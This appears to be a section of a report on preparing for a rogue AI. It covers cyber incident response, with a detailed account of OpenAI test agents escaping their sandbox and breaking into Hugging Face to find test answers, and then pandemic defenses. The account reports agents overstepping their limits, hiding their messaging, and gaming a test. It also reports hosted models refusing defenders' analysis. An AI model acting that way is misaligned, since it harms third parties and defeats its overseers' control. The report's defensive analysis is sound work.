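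NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. It urged organizations to adopt them faster and called for an urgent review of earlier projections because AI is advancing so fast. The panel also mentioned separate attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about the minimum time computers need to solve certain logic puzzles. Computational limits that look fundamental may therefore be conjectures that nobody has yet disproved.

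American agencies have also warned about encryption already in use. On 2 December they said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some current systems but did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, it was not clear at the time whether the warning referred to Anthropic's lattice work. The US National Security Agency (NSA) separately told operators of the government's most sensitive classified and military networks to find and remove several unapproved methods, but did not say that anyone had broken them. It suggested longer keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that cannot change yet. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the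 new algorithms quickly.

These events don't refute RAND's argument, but they show how much it depends on the speed of replacement. A June 2026 executive order gives US agencies until 2035 to finish the move, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and no future upgrade can protect data they have already copied.

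The panel recommends hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. It also recommends approving more alternatives and building systems that let operators replace a failed method quickly. A spare algorithm is something like a mobile reserve, since it is unused until a weakness appears and is useful only if operators can install it in time.

### Working without the computers

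Backups and manual operation matter most when other measures have failed. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the control systems of three distribution companies. Crews drove to the substations and restored power within hours by operating the switches by hand. This worked because the switches still had manual controls and the companies still had people who knew how to use them. A company that has automated its substations and cut its crews may have lost this protection without noticing.

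Backups have limits too. If a hospital keeps daily copies for 30 days, an intruder who hides for 40 days before acting will have contaminated every copy. The patient records may still be usable, but technicians will have to rebuild the software from clean originals. Backups also cannot make stolen records secret again.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants responded to a large cyberattack that a rogue AI might have carried out. Many thought that current capabilities were insufficient and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once an AI had spread so widely. Their priorities for preparing in advance were rapid AI and cyber analysis, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan.

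Even a good backup needs people to restore it. If ten teams can each rebuild a hospital's systems in five days, they can restore ten hospitals in a working week, but an attack on 200 hospitals would keep them busy for 100 days. Most of those hospitals would depend on paper charts during that time.

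## AI-assisted response to cyber intrusions

Cyber incident response means finding an intruder in a computer network, stopping it and repairing what it changed. It is the closest thing in cybersecurity to a mobile reserve, because the same people and software can go to whichever machine the intruder has reached, whether it used a stolen password or an unknown flaw. AI has made some of this work much faster, but the rest still depends on people, hardware and permission to act.

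### From guarding the perimeter to assuming a breach

In the 1990s and early 2000s, organizations mostly guarded the perimeter, the boundary between their network and the internet. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) calls this approach fragile because an intruder who got past the boundary often met little further protection. Organizations later added constant monitoring and security teams, but their software produced more alerts than people could handle. Analysts also tended to treat attacks as isolated events, even when several belonged to one campaign.

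Security teams increasingly assume that an intruder will get in or already has. They maintain barriers but also plan how to detect an intruder, limit where it can go and keep essential services running during the intrusion. Li and Zhu argue that perfect prevention is neither achievable nor affordable. Clausewitz made a similar case for putting a garrison inside a fortress.

Intruders usually move through a network much faster than defenders notice them. Recent editions of *M-Trends*, the annual report on breaches investigated by Google's security company Mandiant, found that the median intruder had been inside for 10 to 14 days before anyone noticed. The security company CrowdStrike found that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine they controlled to another, down from 48 minutes in 2024.

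Such figures leave out intruders that nobody finds. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which a model had reached the internet and compromised a real organization. Two of the organizations had not noticed, according to the Tech Trenches newsletter article *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*.

### The response cycle

Responders usually divide their work into five steps, which can overlap.

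| Step | What AI can do | What often limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: noticing that something is wrong | Link weak signals from many systems | Missing records, or alerts that reach nobody |
| Triage: working out what happened and how serious it is | Read thousands of events and rebuild their sequence | Access to a capable model that will do the work |
| Containment: stopping the spread | Isolate machines and cancel passwords in seconds | Permission to interrupt real services |
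| Eradication: removing the intruder and its way in | List its footholds and help repair the flaws it used | Finding every foothold |
| Recovery: returning to normal | Help rebuild systems and check them | Clean copies, hardware and staff |

Older detection software raises an alarm when activity matches a known pattern. An AI system can also combine events that look harmless individually, such as an odd login, an unfamiliar program and extra outgoing traffic, and connect them with probing from weeks earlier. But it needs logs, the records computers keep of their activity. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, recommends storing these in a separate system protected from tampering. Defenders can also plant fake passwords and servers. Employees have no reason to use them, so any use sets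 off an unusually reliable alarm.

During triage, AI can read far more evidence than a person, but more computing power may not help it much. Tech Trenches describes a study, *Beyond Success Rate*, in which extra computing power improved AI performance on hacking exercises but not on investigations of security logs. Investigators did better by choosing their tools and evidence carefully.

Software can contain an intruder in seconds, but deciding to do so may take hours, because disconnecting a hospital's server could harm patients. Li and Zhu point out that isolating a machine may also reveal to the intruder that someone has noticed it. They recommend that AI handle routine cases and refer high-impact ones to people. CISA advises organizations to name the people who may act and to approve and test their containment measures in advance. This removes much of the delay while keeping people in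 charge.

An AI that can act without asking may do too much. OpenSec, a test published in February 2026, gave AI responders evidence that contained misleading instructions. GPT-5.2 identified the real threat and took containment action in every simulated incident, but it also acted against things that were not threats, with a false-positive rate of 82.5 percent. Newer models may show more restraint.

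Eradication has to be complete, since an intruder can return through a single missed foothold. If there are ten footholds and the team has an independent 95 percent chance of finding each, it will find all ten only about 60 percent of the time. Responders therefore often rebuild a machine from a clean copy instead of trying to find everything the intruder changed.

Faster analysis helps less once another step becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a team takes 24 hours to notice an intruder, 72 hours to work out which systems the intruder has reached, and six hours to agree on containment. If AI cuts the analysis to four hours, the total falls from 102 hours to 34. Making the analysis instant would save only four more hours, while noticing the intruder twice as fast would save 12.

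### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, went through this cycle in July 2026, during one of the first documented intrusions by AI agents acting without human direction. The agents were OpenAI models taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well an AI can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see what they could do.

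Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and stuck agents began looking for solutions elsewhere. They escaped their isolated test environment and used exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the answers.

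The agents first got into Hugging Face's internal systems on Saturday 11 July. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, they went from running commands in one small part of the system to administrator control of several clusters (groups of linked servers) in under 13 hours. By the end of Sunday they had collected passwords and keys for databases, cloud services, internal messaging and code. The last action Hugging Face could recover was on Monday afternoon.

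An AI system at Hugging Face flagged the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model was sorting security alerts, and linking several of them exposed the intrusion. But TryHackMe's *The Agent That Went Rogue*, a training exercise based on the case, says the system did not raise the alert's priority or call the staff on duty, which delayed the team. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

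Once the team was involved, AI agents analyzed more than 17,000 logged events in hours, work that Hugging Face said would usually take days. A later count found about 17,600 actions, or nearly three a minute, from 9 to 13 July, including preparations on other companies' systems. A person who spent one minute on each would need more than seven 40-hour weeks. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from misleading activity.

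Hugging Face closed the flaws, removed the intruder and replaced the affected credentials. It also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, because scattered pieces of test code looked just like malicious software. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem on the case, gave the one-third figure in an article for SANS, a cybersecurity training institute.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, still not knowing who was responsible. It had detected the attack earlier that week, though some later accounts give 16 July as the date it detected or contained it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion the next day, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that OpenAI's investigation had found, which Hugging Face had already done.

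OpenAI's first attempt to remove the agents from its systems had failed. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal software service, the company's security team opened an investigation, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. OpenAI then resumed the tests. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people leading the July response did not know how significant this was. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and OpenAI did not notice for another 11 days.

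### When the hosted models refused

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models that run on their developers' servers. According to Tech Trenches, these were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers.

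The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. By using the model to decode the intruder's data, the team found about four times as many exposed secrets as its first automated scan had, according to Tech Trenches. With the scan alone, it might have left working credentials in place.

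*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, cited the refusals as a reason not to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models perform. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that defenders need tools they can use without asking permission. He has an interest in that conclusion because his company's business depends on open models. The company was more cautious in its disclosure, where it said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

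Those safeguards have a purpose, since a model that analyzes attacks for anyone could also help attackers improve them. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have programs that give approved security workers fuller access, but the middle of an attack is a bad time to apply. Hugging Face recommends that, before an incident, organizations choose and check a model they can run on their own machines. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that teams should test their tools on real malicious material in advance.

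This solution depends on open-weight models, which a rogue AI could also use. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open models at the time. A ban might have made such models harder to get. Hugging Face also had the hardware and specialists to set up a large model at short notice, which many hospitals and water companies lack.

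### How well the response worked

Hugging Face's response shows the main advantage of a mobile reserve. The company had no barrier ready for this attack, did not know who the attacker was and had never dealt with anything quite like it. It still found and removed the intruder before OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. According to the company's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models.

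But the response came too late to stop the agents from taking credentials and gaining control of several clusters. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours to break in, with no security team there to respond. Hugging Face had a security team and AI detection, but the agents spread through its clusters in less time than Astra typically took, over a weekend when the alert did not reach the staff on duty.

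The agents' goal also did a lot to limit the damage. Tech Trenches reports that they were looking for test answers, and that when they tried destructive commands, they used a trial mode that showed the effects without carrying them out. A destructive attacker with the same access could have started deleting data on Sunday. The team could have restored any data it had clean copies of, but users might have been without the service for much longer.

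The next AI intruder might not be as easy to notice. *When the attacker is an AI agent*, by the security company Sophos, argues that the same signals reveal human and AI intruders, and that stealth is hard for AI to learn because there is little public material to train on. But a noisy attack can also hide its most important steps. Hugging Face described the successful path as "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones," as quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. A rogue AI trying to stay hidden could also learn from published accounts of this case.

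Much of the early evidence came from the companies involved. In July, the SANS Internet Storm Center advised readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until an independent party had confirmed it, since the account also advertised how capable OpenAI's models were. In August, an independent review by the research institute METR found that the attack was larger than people had believed. About 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

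### Whether many attacks could exhaust the responders

Hugging Face could give one intrusion its full attention, but a rogue AI might attack hundreds of organizations at once, and many of them would call the same security companies and government agencies for help.

Demand for incident response can rise suddenly. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October 2026, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day, in the spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. The number of reports is only a rough guide to the workload, because one breach at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to report.

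In the United States, too, CISA had responded by November 2026 to numerous intrusions by people using AI agents against federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October (Newsweek, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*). Like Britain's NCSC, CISA found that attackers were using AI to exploit familiar weaknesses faster. It adds that they are attacking more organizations and trying more routes.

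People direct these campaigns, but responders would face similar work if a rogue AI did. The reports establish a rise in demand, not that responders have run out of capacity. Queueing theory suggests that if they do, it could happen abruptly. In a simple model where incidents arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average time from an incident's arrival to its resolution is

1/(c − a) days

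where c is the number of incidents the team can handle per day and a is the number that arrive. A team that can handle ten a day resolves each in about five hours on average if five arrive, and in a full day if nine arrive. At 9.9 a day, the average is ten days. At ten or more, the backlog has no limit.

An increase like Japan's would overwhelm even a team with plenty of spare capacity. Suppose a team could handle 400 incidents a month, twice the spring maximum. In 16 days it would get through about 213 of the 830 incidents, leaving more than 600 waiting.

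AI can expand response capacity, but only for work it can do. If each incident takes 20 hours of analysis and 20 hours of hands-on repair, AI that makes the analysis ten times as fast reduces the total from 40 hours to 22. The same staff can then handle 1.8 times as many incidents. Even with instant analysis, they could handle only twice as many, far short of Japan's nearly eightfold rise. Further gains would have to come from automating repairs, adding trained people and preventing more intrusions.

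Cost may also limit how much AI defenders can use. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report by Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, warned that organizations might not be able to afford the most capable AI for everything they need to protect, while attackers could still use it on one part. Attackers also have to pay only for the hours of the attack, whereas defenders may need AI running around the clock. Tech Trenches calculated that running one unit of Microsoft's security AI continuously costs about $35,000 a year, although customers with the most expensive licenses get an allowance for free.

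An attacker could also waste responders' time without breaking into anything else. At Hugging Face, the agents left so much confusing evidence that the team rebuilt systems it might otherwise have kept, though there was no sign that the agents did this on purpose. A rogue AI that understood the effect could create false evidence with little effort. Responders can rebuild from clean copies without interpreting all the evidence, but this takes up staff and hardware that the next victim may need.

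US authorities are trying to reduce the number of successful intrusions and the delay in responding to them. Besides the usual advice to expose less to the internet and patch software promptly, CISA recommends practicing for attacks by AI agents. According to Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, the FBI's six-step Countershift program is also meant to speed up response and get reports to the people who can act on them.

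### Ten practices for companies whose agents get out

In October 2026 three US agencies published advice for the other side of such an incident, the organization whose AI agents cause it. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. "Super intelligence" is the term it uses for AI. Its ten voluntary practices follow a cycle similar to the one that cyber responders use:

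- **Prepare:** build technical controls, and get staff and the organization ready to respond.
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and test and protect the monitors themselves.
- **Respond:** collect and analyze evidence, and limit and shut down the unwanted activity.
- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume.
- **Report:** coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

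The advice on preparation is the most relevant to a rogue AI. Companies should assume that agents will often find and exploit security mistakes. They should give agents only the access they need, send any necessary internet traffic through a monitored gateway and restrict the channels an agent could use to copy a model's weights. They should also build ways to stop agents quickly and practice using them. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing AI test environments.

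The recovery practice addresses the mistake OpenAI made in early July, when it resumed testing before it understood how its agents were communicating. But a company under pressure to finish a test or release a model can ignore voluntary advice, and checking containment properly may mean keeping expensive equipment idle.

The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set. The definition covers the Hugging Face case and agents that make unauthorized payments or move machinery without permission. It does not cover a rogue AI that someone deliberately instructed to escape or attack, although its victims would need much the same help.

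Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argued that the guidance leaves victims exposed. It tells companies to coordinate with affected parties and set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents, but a company can warn victims only after it notices that its agents have escaped. OpenAI alerted Hugging Face on 19 July, six days after the last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack. By then Hugging Face had removed the intruder without knowing whose it was.

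## Detecting and answering an engineered outbreak

Responders to a cyberattack can copy a repair to every victim once they have one, but responders to an epidemic have to find sick people, manufacture physical supplies and deliver them by hand while the disease keeps spreading. An engineered pathogen, one that someone has built or altered on purpose, might also be new to doctors. Most of the work would still be the same as in a natural outbreak, so natural outbreaks are the best evidence of how long it would take.

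The largest recent outbreak is in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which declared it on 15 May 2026. It is caused by Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire Ebola virus, and has become the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record, with 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths by 29 November, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

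### From the first symptoms to a vaccine

The table combines times from the Bundibugyo and COVID-19 outbreaks.

| Step | Time it took | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the outbreak | 11 days from the first known symptoms (Bundibugyo) | Searching health records and genetic data for unusual patterns |
| Identifying the pathogen | 9 more days (Bundibugyo) | Reading genetic data, but not moving samples |
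| Designing a vaccine | 2 days from the genome (COVID-19) | Most of the work, though it is already quick |
| Making the active ingredient for a first trial | 14 days (Bundibugyo) | Probably little |
| Testing whether the vaccine works | 128 days from the start of final trials to authorization (COVID-19) | Paperwork and analysis, but not the wait for infections |
| Delivery | About a year to vaccinate half the world (COVID-19) | Planning, but not the work of nurses and drivers |

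Clinics can notice an outbreak only after people fall ill and someone suspects an unusual cause. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) traced the earliest known symptoms in the DRC to 24 April. The World Health Organization heard of a deadly illness there on 5 May, according to *Donor dependency and pandemic readiness*, and on 14 May the national laboratory found an ebolavirus in eight of 13 samples. The virus had probably been spreading for several weeks by then. *The cost of blind spots* argues that the 2025 closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, weakened the world's ability to detect outbreaks.

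Sequencing sewage could reveal a pathogen that spreads before it causes symptoms. A laboratory reads all the genetic material in a sample, without looking for any particular species, and software searches for fragments that are growing exponentially more common. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022) estimated that the United States could do this at all 328 of its ports of entry for less than $1 billion a year. A basic global network at major airports might cost only tens of millions of dollars. Tests for known pathogens are more sensitive, but they can miss a pathogen nobody thought to look for.

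Even sewage sequencing would miss the first cases. Suppose it can detect a pathogen once one in 10,000 people in a city of ten million has caught it. That is 1,000 infections, or about ten doublings from a single case. If cases double every three days, detection would take about 30 days. A system ten times as sensitive would detect the pathogen about ten days earlier.

Identifying the virus in the DRC took nine days from the first alert, although scientists had known about it for nearly two decades and tests for it existed. Nuzzo (2026), in *Known pathogen, unprepared system*, blames the lack of a system for getting those tests into use, and expects a new pathogen to be harder still. She recommends tests that laboratories can adapt to a whole family of viruses, and more sequencing laboratories in each region.

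Vaccine design is already fast. Scientists in China published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and two days later the American company Moderna and US government researchers had settled on a vaccine design. The first volunteer received the Moderna vaccine on 16 March. Final trials of the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines both began on 27 July, and Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech one on 2 December. That was 326 days after the genome appeared, and instant design by AI would have saved about two of them.

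AI may help more before an outbreak, by designing vaccines that work against many related viruses. Researchers at the University of Cambridge used AI to find features that the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19 share with related animal viruses, and built a vaccine around them. *World's first AI‑designed vaccine explained*, published by the vaccine alliance Gavi in June 2026, describes the vaccine's trial as the first human trial of an AI-designed vaccine. The vaccine was safe and produced antibodies that recognized several of these viruses, but the immune responses were modest. Larger trials still have to show whether it prevents infection.

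Such vaccines also need slow laboratory work. Jonathan Heeney, whose company designs them with AI, said in Gavi's *Could AI help us develop vaccines against viruses that don’t yet exist?* that his team might make the 10 to 20 most promising designs and test each one. A stockpile of a successful broad vaccine could cover a whole family of viruses. That breadth would have mattered in the DRC, because a licensed Ebola vaccine already existed but was for the Zaire virus.

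Human trials are harder to speed up because researchers have to wait for immune systems to respond and then see who catches the disease. AI can at least help with the documents. The health nonprofit PATH reports in *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials* that it and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, have assessed AI for drafting trial protocols.

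### The 100 Days Mission in practice

The 100 Days Mission is an international goal of having tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat, less than a third of the time the first COVID-19 vaccine took. The secretariat that promotes the mission considers the goal impossible in many regions, according to Health Policy Watch's *geopolitical risk is undermining global pandemic preparedness*.

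The Bundibugyo outbreak was a hard test of the goal. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) describes the response from inside CEPI. Within three days of the international emergency declaration, CEPI activated six networks of laboratories, manufacturers and other specialists it had set up in advance. Within two weeks it was funding three vaccines, each based on a different technology. The first volunteers received experimental doses 80 days after the DRC reported its first case, but by day 100 no vaccine had been approved. Reaching the first doses had taken more than twice as long in the West African epidemic of 2014–16.

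A vaccine designed for the virus entered an efficacy trial only on 30 November, 199 days after the DRC declared the outbreak. According to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026), the manufacturer had already made about 620,000 doses, so health workers can start using them at once if the vaccine works, though the doses are wasted if it fails. The trial vaccinates contacts of confirmed patients, which takes far fewer doses than vaccinating everyone but depends on finding them.

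Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues (2026) reported in *Notes from the Field* that responders in the DRC had missed their targets for case alerts, contact tracing, laboratory testing, isolation and safe burials. Lurie and Kelland warned in August that this work was too weak to support an effective vaccine rollout.

Uganda stopped the same virus without a vaccine. Gavi's *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* reports that health officials traced and quarantined contacts as soon as a laboratory confirmed the first case. They began admitting patients to an isolation unit within six hours and set up mobile laboratories in two border towns within 24 hours. Uganda had only 20 cases, 15 of which came from the DRC.

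Uganda's responders had dealt with eight earlier Ebola outbreaks, and they did not have to catch up with weeks of undetected spread in a conflict zone. But their success shows that a mobile reserve that arrives early can work against disease. The part of the reserve that arrived in time was trained people, beds and laboratories.

### How far an outbreak spreads in 100 days

An idealized outbreak that starts from one case and doubles every d days reaches

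2^(t/d)

cases after t days. If cases double every three days, 100 days is enough for 33 doublings, which would be more cases than there are people in the world. At six days the outbreak reaches about 100,000 cases, and at 12 days about 320.

To see what it takes to slow an outbreak this much, suppose each patient infects four others six days later. Cases then quadruple every six days, so they double every three days.

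| Reduction in transmission | People each patient infects | Doubling time | Cases after 50 days | Cases after 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 days | About 100,000 | More than the world's population |
| 50% | 2 | 6 days | About 320 | About 100,000 |
| About 65% | About 1.4 | 12 days | About 18 | About 320 |
| 80% | 0.8 | None, because the outbreak shrinks | About 5 in total | About 5 in total |

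In this formula, making cases take twice as long to double helps as much as halving the time to a vaccine. If cases double every six days, there will be about 100,000 by day 100. Having a vaccine by day 50, or slowing the spread by half and having one by day 100, would reduce the number of cases when the vaccine arrives to about 320. But efforts to slow the spread can begin before anyone has identified the pathogen, and if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, the outbreak ends without a vaccine.

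The mission's 100 days also start only when someone identifies the threat. If the outbreak with a six-day doubling time spreads unnoticed for 30 days first, it doubles five more times and reaches 3.3 million cases instead of 100,000 by the time the vaccine is ready.

Real outbreaks rarely keep up their early pace. *Early epidemiological and spatial assessment of the Bundibugyo virus outbreak 2026* (Ebengo, Akilimali et al., 2026) estimated that cases in the DRC were doubling about every ten days at first. Confirmed cases then rose from 1,000 on 24 June to 12,366 on 29 November, an average of one doubling every 44 days. Had they kept doubling every ten days, there would have been more than 50 million. Delays in testing make both rates uncertain. The outbreak slowed before anyone had a proven vaccine, possibly because of people's own precautions as well as the official response.

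### Esvelt's case for preventing infection

Kevin Esvelt, who helped run the test of DNA suppliers, proposes addressing this problem through delay, detection and defense. Delay means keeping dangerous knowledge and materials from attackers, partly by screening DNA synthesis orders. Detection means sequencing samples at travel hubs. Defense means preventing infection, which Esvelt considers the only reliable protection against an engineered pandemic.

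Esvelt thinks vaccines are too slow a response to an engineered outbreak, even if designing one takes only a day. He points to the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, which infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe within 100 days of being sequenced in November 2021. An attacker might also choose or alter a pathogen so that existing vaccines and drugs fail against it.

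An outbreak that began in several places at once would leave even less time. Starting with 16 cases instead of one puts the outbreak four doublings ahead, which gives defenders 12 fewer days if cases double every three days. The strain on responders could matter more. Uganda could concentrate on a few patients and their contacts, and other countries could send help to the DRC. If many countries had outbreaks at the same time, few would have teams to spare. If the outbreaks involved different pathogens, each might also need its own vaccine and trials.

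Esvelt was writing about human attackers. He thinks that powerful states have little use for such pathogens, because nobody can reliably target them, and that threats of punishment would not stop people who want mass death. A rogue AI might be at least as hard to deter, since it cannot catch the disease.

Respirators and clean air avoid much of this problem because they block particles regardless of their contents, and they work at any stage of an outbreak. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, a follow-up by Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, still includes medical research in its plan, alongside protective equipment, ventilation and germicidal light.

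### Respirators, filters and far-UVC light

Respirators are meant above all for the people who keep food, water, power, policing and health care going. Esvelt estimates that these essential workers make up about 10 percent of the US population. A society could collapse without them, whether they stay home or fall ill, even if most people survive the disease.

He favors powered respirators, in which a small pump pushes filtered air into a mask. He roughly estimates that someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious doses, and that a good powered respirator would reduce that to between one and six. Measles is among the most contagious diseases, so the same equipment should do better against most others.

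In 2022 Esvelt thought that no affordable respirator was yet comfortable and foolproof enough for untrained people to wear throughout a pandemic, although making one probably required no scientific breakthrough. He also judged that even the best-prepared countries lacked enough protective equipment for most of their key workers. He estimated that stockpiling and distributing enough for a seventh of the population would cost under $300 per person. Unlike building filters, respirators depend on a warning, because people have to receive them and put them on.

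Ventilation and filters work without anyone making decisions during the outbreak. In a well-mixed room, the amount of virus in the air is roughly inversely proportional to how often the system replaces or cleans the air. Going from two air changes an hour to six cuts that amount by about two-thirds. Aircraft cabins get more than 20 when their ventilation is running, but matching that in ordinary buildings is expensive and often noisy.

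The benefit depends heavily on how many buildings have such systems. Suppose 80 percent of transmission in the earlier example happens through shared indoor air. If every building had filters that removed two-thirds of the virus, total transmission would fall by 53 percent, enough to raise the doubling time from three days to more than six. If only half of the indoor transmission happens in buildings with filters, total transmission falls by 27 percent, the doubling time rises to just 3.9 days, and the outbreak still reaches about 60 million cases in 100 days.

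Far-UVC is ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 200 to 230 nanometers. It kills viruses and bacteria, but proteins absorb it so strongly that it hardly penetrates the outer layers of skin and eyes. According to Esvelt, each dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimeter removes about 90 percent of pathogens. One American safety body allows 478 millijoules per square centimeter of skin per day, or about 1 per minute over eight hours, so lamps at this limit would remove about 90 percent of the pathogens in a room's air every minute or two.

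The lamps would do much less for people talking face to face, because a breath can pass between them in about a second. In that time, the same lamps would remove only 2 to 4 percent of the pathogens, and removing most of them would take about 60 times as much light. Esvelt suggests turning up the lamps only while people talk or cough, if further studies show this is safe. He doubts that current lamps alone could contain a new disease as contagious as measles.

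Early evidence on the safety of far-UVC light was encouraging, with hairless mice prone to skin cancer showing no effects after 66 weeks of exposure. But there were few such studies, and an international safety body kept its exposure limit at about one-twentieth of the American one. Strong far-UVC light can also produce ozone, which has to be kept at safe levels. As of 2022, nobody had tested how much the lamps reduce transmission between people. Esvelt proposed installing them at many sites of one organization, switching them on at a random half of the sites, and comparing infections over a year.

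At 2022 prices, the lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square meters. In an office with 10 square meters per worker, that is $1,000 to $2,000 a year for each worker. Esvelt cites an estimate that ordinary infectious diseases cost the United States about $2,000 per worker in 2017, so lamps at those prices would have to prevent at least half of that loss to pay for themselves. LEDs could make far-UVC much cheaper, but they first had to become at least 50 times as efficient.

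### The case for vaccines and hospitals

Defenses that rely mainly on clean air would have done little to stop the Bundibugyo outbreak, because the virus spreads through contact with body fluids. Health workers need gowns and gloves as well as masks, and families need safe ways to care for the sick and bury the dead.

Vaccines also protect people at home and in conversation, when they take off their respirators and lamps do little. Lurie and Kelland accept that the response in the DRC was too slow, but conclude that governments should prepare more of the chain in advance. They want more research on the most threatening virus families, factories that can switch between vaccines, trial sites ready to open, and money available from the first day. In August, CEPI needed another $128 million to keep its Bundibugyo program on schedule. CEPI (2026) announced in September that Ethiopia, Norway and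 the United Kingdom had pledged $240 million for its next five-year plan. Brown University Pandemic Center's *Report Release* (2026) presents a study of how defense and health agencies could work together toward the 100-day goal.

A factory that can make many vaccines is a mobile reserve, because its owners can wait until an outbreak begins to choose which disease to target. The Oxford vaccine now on trial in the DRC uses the same technology as the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. Because that technology can be adapted to different diseases, the first doses were ready sooner, but the new vaccine still needs its own trials.

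Hospital readiness can save lives before a vaccine is available. In Uganda, 2 of 20 patients (10 percent) died, compared with 49 percent of confirmed patients in the DRC. A difference this large is unlikely to be luck, although Uganda may also have found its patients earlier. Hospitals have limited capacity, however, and may be unable to give 20,000 patients the care they can give 20.

There is a strong case against relying on a medical reserve alone in a fast airborne pandemic. Even a vaccine that met the 100-day goal could arrive after most people had been exposed, and the DRC has waited twice that long for an efficacy trial of a vaccine designed for its outbreak. Respirators and clean air are the most promising protection for those first months because they could already be working when the first patient falls ill. But the argument that they could contain an engineered pandemic rests largely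 on Esvelt's 2022 analysis and laboratory results, and it applies only to pathogens that spread through the air.

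## Shutting down a rogue AI that has spread

DNA screening, software repairs and vaccines each protect against a particular kind of harm. If a rogue AI is causing several kinds at once, or nobody can tell what it will do next, responders can try to stop the AI itself. In principle this works against every route of attack, because the AI has to keep running to use any of them. But an AI that has spread shares computers, networks and power lines with everyone else, so shutting those down to stop it could do enormous damage.

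### What a rogue AI needs to keep running

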